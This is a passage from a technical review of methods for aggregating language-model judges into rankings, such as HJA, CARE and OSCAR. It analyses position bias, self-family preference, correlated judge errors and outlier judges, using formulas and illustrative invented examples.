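| In-house | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Yu and colleagues report that every method reversed the ranking on the in-house data. A complete reversal would give a correlation of −1. The correlation of −0.33 is what we would expect if the 15 weakest models moved above the other 30 and the order within each group stayed the same. That error is just as damaging for anyone who wants to know which model is best.

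HJA kept more of the original order on the three public datasets, but on two of them it still lost most of that order, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.23. It protected the order substantially only on UltraFeedback, and the correlation there varied greatly (standard deviation 0.33) between runs that differed only in the source's random choices.

This variation may arise because the source is perfectly consistent. It never chooses an item outside the favoured group over one inside it, so without a penalty its scores for the group can grow without limit and dominate the average that forms HJA's consensus. The consensus would then depend partly on when the algorithm stops. This could happen even though HJA gives each judge equal weight, which should limit the source's influence. On Chatbot Arena, the source supplies half of the comparisons but counts as one judge in 11.

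The sensitivity-only fit reached its limit of 100 iterations without converging, so its figures may not come from the model's best fit. HJA and the pooled model both met their stopping rules.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that severe coordinated bias can distort the consensus, and they do not recommend HJA for certifying a ranking when judges may be adversarial.

### Display order

A later paper, *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), re-examined several of the datasets, including the in-house data, and found that the order of the answers is an important influence on these judges. None of the three models includes it. When the DeepSeek judge saw the same two answers in both orders, it picked the first one more than 99% of the time. Its very low sensitivity in JA-Ranking had made it look like it was guessing.

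Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results does not solve the problem. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers with probability $p$. After averaging, it appears to have no preference between them, as it should. But a strong preference for the first position leaves little room for quality to affect the choice. For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is

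$$4p(1-p)\times\text{true sensitivity}$$

With $p=0.9$, the judge appears only 36% as sensitive as it really is.

The OSCAR model adds terms for position, answer length and model family to the sensitivity-only formula. On prompts held out from the in-house data, the drop in sensitivity closely matched the prediction for the 15 judges that could be tested. Across four datasets, allowing for position reduced log loss, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes.

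Some of HJA's gain in accuracy could also come from position bias rather than disagreement about the answers. If an item appears first more often than its rivals, judges who favour the first position will seem to favour that item, and HJA may fit this as a shared taste. Random held-out comparisons would not reveal the mistake if they had the same imbalance. Adding a position term to HJA and to the simpler models would show how much of the gain remains.

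### Missing baselines and independent tests

On the real data, Yu and colleagues compared HJA only with models that give every judge the same order, not with cluster models, nuclear-norm collaborative ranking or separate fits. HJA's better predictions therefore support allowing judges to have different orders. They do not show that a few shared patterns describe the differences best, since two clusters of judges might predict just as well.

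Separate fits would have been practical, since the four datasets have 30 to 97 comparisons per free parameter in such a fit. If separate fits predicted held-out choices as well as HJA, the low-rank assumption would add little.

A comparison of HJA's consensus with human judgment is also missing. Xu and colleagues checked JA-Ranking's order against human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the same check would be easy to run on HJA. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) used human ratings to test a method that estimates each judge's reliability separately for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The method's pairwise version matched or beat the existing methods Ahn compared it with.

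No one appears to have published an independent replication of the HJA experiments as of early December 2026. The code and all four datasets are public, so other researchers could repeat the tests and add the missing baselines without collecting new verdicts.

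## Checking judges for outliers, family preference and shared errors

HJA's fitted values can help an analyst find judges that need a closer look. Yu and colleagues read each judge's sensitivity alongside its residual leverage, which is the length of the judge's row in the residual matrix:

$$h_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(UV^\top\big)_{ki}^2}$$

In the coding example, the expert's residual is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which gives a leverage of $\sqrt{1.5}=1.22$. Each generalist's leverage is half that, 0.61.

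A judge with larger scores tends to have both a higher sensitivity and a higher leverage. Yu and colleagues therefore also compute a relative leverage, which divides $h_k$ by the length of the judge's consensus part, $\gamma_k\mu$. The invented score matrix gives these values:

| | Sensitivity | Leverage | Relative leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Judge 2 | 1.69 | 1.18 | 0.27 |
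| Judge 3 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Judge 4 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Judges 1 and 2 differ only in sharpness and have the same relative leverage, while judge 3 stands out on both measures. Among judges with low sensitivity, high leverage distinguishes dissenters from guessers.

High leverage is a reason to examine a judge, but not to remove it. The coding expert has the highest leverage on its panel and is the only judge to identify the bug.

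A judge with low leverage can still be unusual, because leverage covers only the patterns in the fit. If the fit has one residual pattern, a judge with a quirk that no other judge shares can have almost no leverage. That judge's held-out choices will be harder to predict than its sensitivity suggests, so checking the model's accuracy for each judge separately can reveal such judges.

### The case of GLM-4.5-Air

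GLM-4.5-Air had the highest sensitivity in Yu and colleagues' analysis, and also unusually high leverage. It separated the items sharply along the consensus, but it also had strong preferences opposed to those of the main group of judges. An analyst who looked only at sensitivity would have taken it for the best judge. JA-Ranking, by contrast, estimated its sensitivity on MT-Bench as below average.

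This outlier also affected the estimates for other judges. In the first fits to MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, Llama 4 Scout's judgments seemed to be little more than noise. When Yu and colleagues removed GLM-4.5-Air and refitted the model, Scout's estimated sensitivity was moderate.

The likely cause is that a judge with very large scores pulls HJA's consensus towards its own order, which raises its own sensitivity and lowers the others'. An invented panel of four shows the effect:

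| | Scores for A, B, C | Sensitivity | Leverage | Sensitivity without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary judges | 1, 0, −1 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Third judge | 1, −1, 0 | −0.10 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| Outlier | 0, 7, −7 | 3.33 | 3.24 | |

With the outlier included, the consensus is (0.75, 1.5, −2.25), which ranks B first. The third judge ranks B last, so it hardly seems to respond to the consensus. Removing the outlier changes the consensus to (1, −0.33, −0.67), which ranks A first, and the third judge follows it fairly well.

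An analyst can estimate each judge's influence without refitting the model. If the other judges' scores stay the same, removing judge $k$ from a panel of $K$ changes the consensus by

$$\frac{\mu-S_k}{K-1}$$

where $S_k$ is the judge's row of scores. If this changes the order of the leading items, the analyst should report both rankings and look at the judge's verdicts. If the scores are large only because the judge nearly always repeats its choices, a penalty is a better remedy than removal.

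### Biclustering and self-preference

Biclustering reorders both the rows and columns of a matrix so that similar judges are grouped together, as are similar items. Yu and colleagues applied it to the fitted score matrices after removing GLM-4.5-Air. In the in-house data, the Qwen judges had similar scores, and so did the Kimi and Moonshot judges. The DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OpenAI judges formed a looser group. Among the items, older and smaller models formed one block, and recent models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and others formed another.

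These blocks are weak evidence for the family-level preferences that Yu and colleagues infer from them. They clustered the full scores, not the residuals, so the item blocks probably reflect quality more than taste. Two Qwen judges can also have similar scores without favouring Qwen models. A simple test would shuffle the judges' family labels many times and check whether judges within real families are more alike than judges within shuffled ones.

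If judges favoured their own families, the residual matrix would have high values where a judge meets a relative. Yu and colleagues saw no such pattern in the Chatbot Arena data, and suggest that the judges' not knowing which model wrote each answer may be the reason. There are other possible explanations:

- The 20 items are chatbots from 2023, such as GPT-4, Vicuna and Koala, and few have a close relative among the judges. One that does is ChatGLM-6B, which comes from the developer of GLM-4.5-Air, the judge that Yu and colleagues had removed.
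- They fitted one residual pattern. If four equally represented families each favour themselves equally, it generally takes three patterns to describe this, and a single pattern captures only between a third and a half of it.
- Each judge compared each item about 100 times, so a separate estimate of one score has a standard error of about 0.2. A preference of 0.3 would be easy to miss by eye.

### Measuring family preference

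Awuni and colleagues tested for this effect with four model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which served as both judges and candidates. Each judge compared all six pairs of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both display orders.

A natural measure of a judge's bias is its support for its own family minus its average support for the other three, where support is the share of comparisons a candidate wins, with ties counting half. The table compares this naive score with the corrected one that Awuni and colleagues propose.

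| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive score (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same lift under the corrected score, which holds the candidate fixed and compares judges. The naive score makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because it ignores that the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

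To see why the naive score fails, write judge $j$'s support for candidate $c$ as

$$P_{jc}=\tfrac12+b_c+d_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $d_{jc}$ is the judge's particular preference for it. Both average to zero over candidates, and $d_{jc}$ also averages to zero over judges. For family $f$, the two scores are then

$$\text{naive}=\tfrac43\,(b_f+d_{ff})\qquad\text{corrected}=\tfrac43\,d_{ff}$$

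The naive score mixes strength with preference. Across the four families, its correlation with the candidates' Bradley–Terry scores was 0.95, compared with −0.24 for the corrected score. HJA makes a similar correction by subtracting the consensus before looking for disagreement.

The factor of $\tfrac43$ arises because every comparison has a winner and a loser. A judge that favours its own family has to give the other families less support, which lowers their baselines. If all four judges are equally biased, a quarter of each lift comes from the other judges' preferences for their own families.

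The average lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Differences in quality do not seem to explain it, since the effect barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the candidates' strength, style and length, or for blind human judgments on 248 of the comparisons. The human check is imperfect, because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Judges may prefer their own family's answers partly because those answers are more familiar. On average, they gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated preference by 61%, but that does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

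Panel composition therefore matters, which is consistent with the 18.5% of outcomes that changed. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. All the judges were older open-weight models, so the effect may differ in size for current models.

### Position effects

In the same experiment, 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. They show that ordinary inconsistency cannot produce so many reversals. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of position, the chance that its two choices differ is

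$$2p(1-p)\le\tfrac12$$

If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, the chance of a reversal is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is above one half unless $q$ is 0.5. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its choices, which would correspond to picking the first answer 88% of the time. Llama's 47.3% and Qwen's 42.1% are below one half, but could still come from a milder position bias, inconsistency or both.

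The usual remedy is to count a pair as a tie when the judge reverses its choice, but this also discards any real preference the judge had. Among pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times, the average family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. These consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear more than others, so 21.1 is not a better estimate.

Position bias can also look like family bias. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, but most of Gemma's choices seem to have followed position. An analyst should therefore check each judge's reversal rate before interpreting its residual.

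### Errors that every judge shares

Residuals show only how judges differ from one another. If every judge favours long answers equally, that preference becomes part of the consensus and doesn't appear in the residuals.

Suppose a panel consists of four copies of judge 3 from the invented score matrix, which scores the items (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5) because it favors the longer answers, B and D. The consensus matches judge 3's scores, every sensitivity is 1 and every leverage is zero, so the panel looks perfect. If judge 1 is added, with scores of (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) because it ignores length, its leverage is 1.53, compared with 0.38 for each copy of judge 3. The only judge without the length bias therefore looks like the outlier.

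Real judges share many errors. Kohli had nine language models label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi=0.391$. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

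Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.391 never raises the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, even though the weights came from the human labels.

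Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three language-model judges on 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

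These results probably overstate the problem for pairwise rankings. When a human label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Most of the judges Rao and Callison-Burch tested also gave lower grades than people did, which would not matter in pairwise comparisons. But Kohli tested the nine judges on RewardBench, a set of pairwise comparisons with known answers, and found that they were again worth about two votes.

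### CARE

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tries to separate quality from shared biases without any human labels. They first presented it at a 2025 workshop, as *From Many Voices to One*. The version for numerical scores works as follows:

1. Calculate how the judges' scores vary together across many responses, and invert the resulting covariance matrix. In the inverse, $\Theta$, an entry of zero means that two judges are unrelated once the others are taken into account.
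2. Split the inverse into two parts, $\Theta=A-L$. The matrix $A$ is sparse (mostly zeros) and contains direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank and contains the effects of hidden factors on many judges. Penalties on the entries of $A$ and on the nuclear norm of $L$ keep the two apart.
3. Extract the hidden factors from $L$, and treat the strongest as quality and the others as confounders.
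4. Combine the judges' scores, weighting each judge by its link to the quality factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no answers and pairwise choices. It finds three groups of judges with no direct links between groups and analyses how the three groups' scores vary together. These three-way relationships can remove the rotation ambiguity left by looking only at pairs of judges.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the first version can identify the factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent, differ in strength and have perpendicular sets of links to the judges. The last condition fails in the most worrying case, where a bias such as length raises every judge's score, as quality should. Each judge's link to quality times its link to length is then positive, so these products cannot add up to zero, as perpendicular links require. The theorem allows small departures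 from this condition, but a strong bias that affects all judges in the same direction is not a small one.

If every judge gives length the same weight relative to quality, no method can separate the two from the scores alone, because every judge's scores depend on the same weighted sum of the two. CARE can therefore help only when judges share a bias to different degrees.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges. On all six datasets of numerical scores, the first version had a lower error than the methods they compared it with. Its largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, where its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting but only 9% lower than that of simple averaging. CARE-Tensor beat every competing method on five of the six datasets of yes-or-no or pairwise answers. The first version did worse than simple averaging on three of these six. On SHP, which contains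 preferences between Reddit replies, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for averaging.

Another test measured the effect of a known bias by adding fake citations to responses. The panel's average score changed by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's score changed by 0.23, so CARE reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### What outside labels add

Some methods can at least suggest which decisions to check without using labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives each panel decision a risk score. The score is high if the panel is nearly split, if judges' probabilities differ from those predicted from the other judges, or if swapping the answers or rewording the instructions changes the result. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority vote of 17 judges disagreed with the human choice 34.3% of the time. The rate was 19.5% among the half of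 decisions with the lowest risk scores, and 22.2% when the best of four simpler scores was used to select the half.

Errors that judges share are the hardest to find by comparing judges. Ba and colleagues note that uncertainty can stay low when judges confidently agree on a wrong answer. Swapping the order of the answers reveals a preference for the first position, but not a preference for longer answers.

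Finding a bias that the judges share requires evidence from outside the comparisons, as does telling errors from tastes. One option is to edit answers in a way that should not matter, such as adding padding, and see whether the panel's preference changes. Another is to label a sample of comparisons independently. The sample should include comparisons on which the judges were unanimous, because no measure of disagreement would flag those. If nine of 100 sampled unanimous verdicts are wrong, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is probably between 5% and 16%.

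With enough labels, the analyst can also test for a particular bias. Let $\ell_i$ be the length of item $i$'s answers, and fit

$$P(\text{the label favours } i \text{ over } j)=\sigma\big(a(\mu_i-\mu_j)+b(\ell_i-\ell_j)\big)$$

A clearly negative $b$ means that longer answers do worse on the labels than the consensus predicts, so the panel overrates length.

Language models should not help to produce these labels. Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench 2 partly because some of its labels came from GPT-4o and Claude, which could hide errors those models share with the judges. Votes from ordinary users can also hide shared errors. Xu and colleagues showed that JA-Ranking's order closely matches human votes on Chatbot Arena, but if voters like long answers as much as the judges do, that agreement cannot reveal their shared bias toward length.
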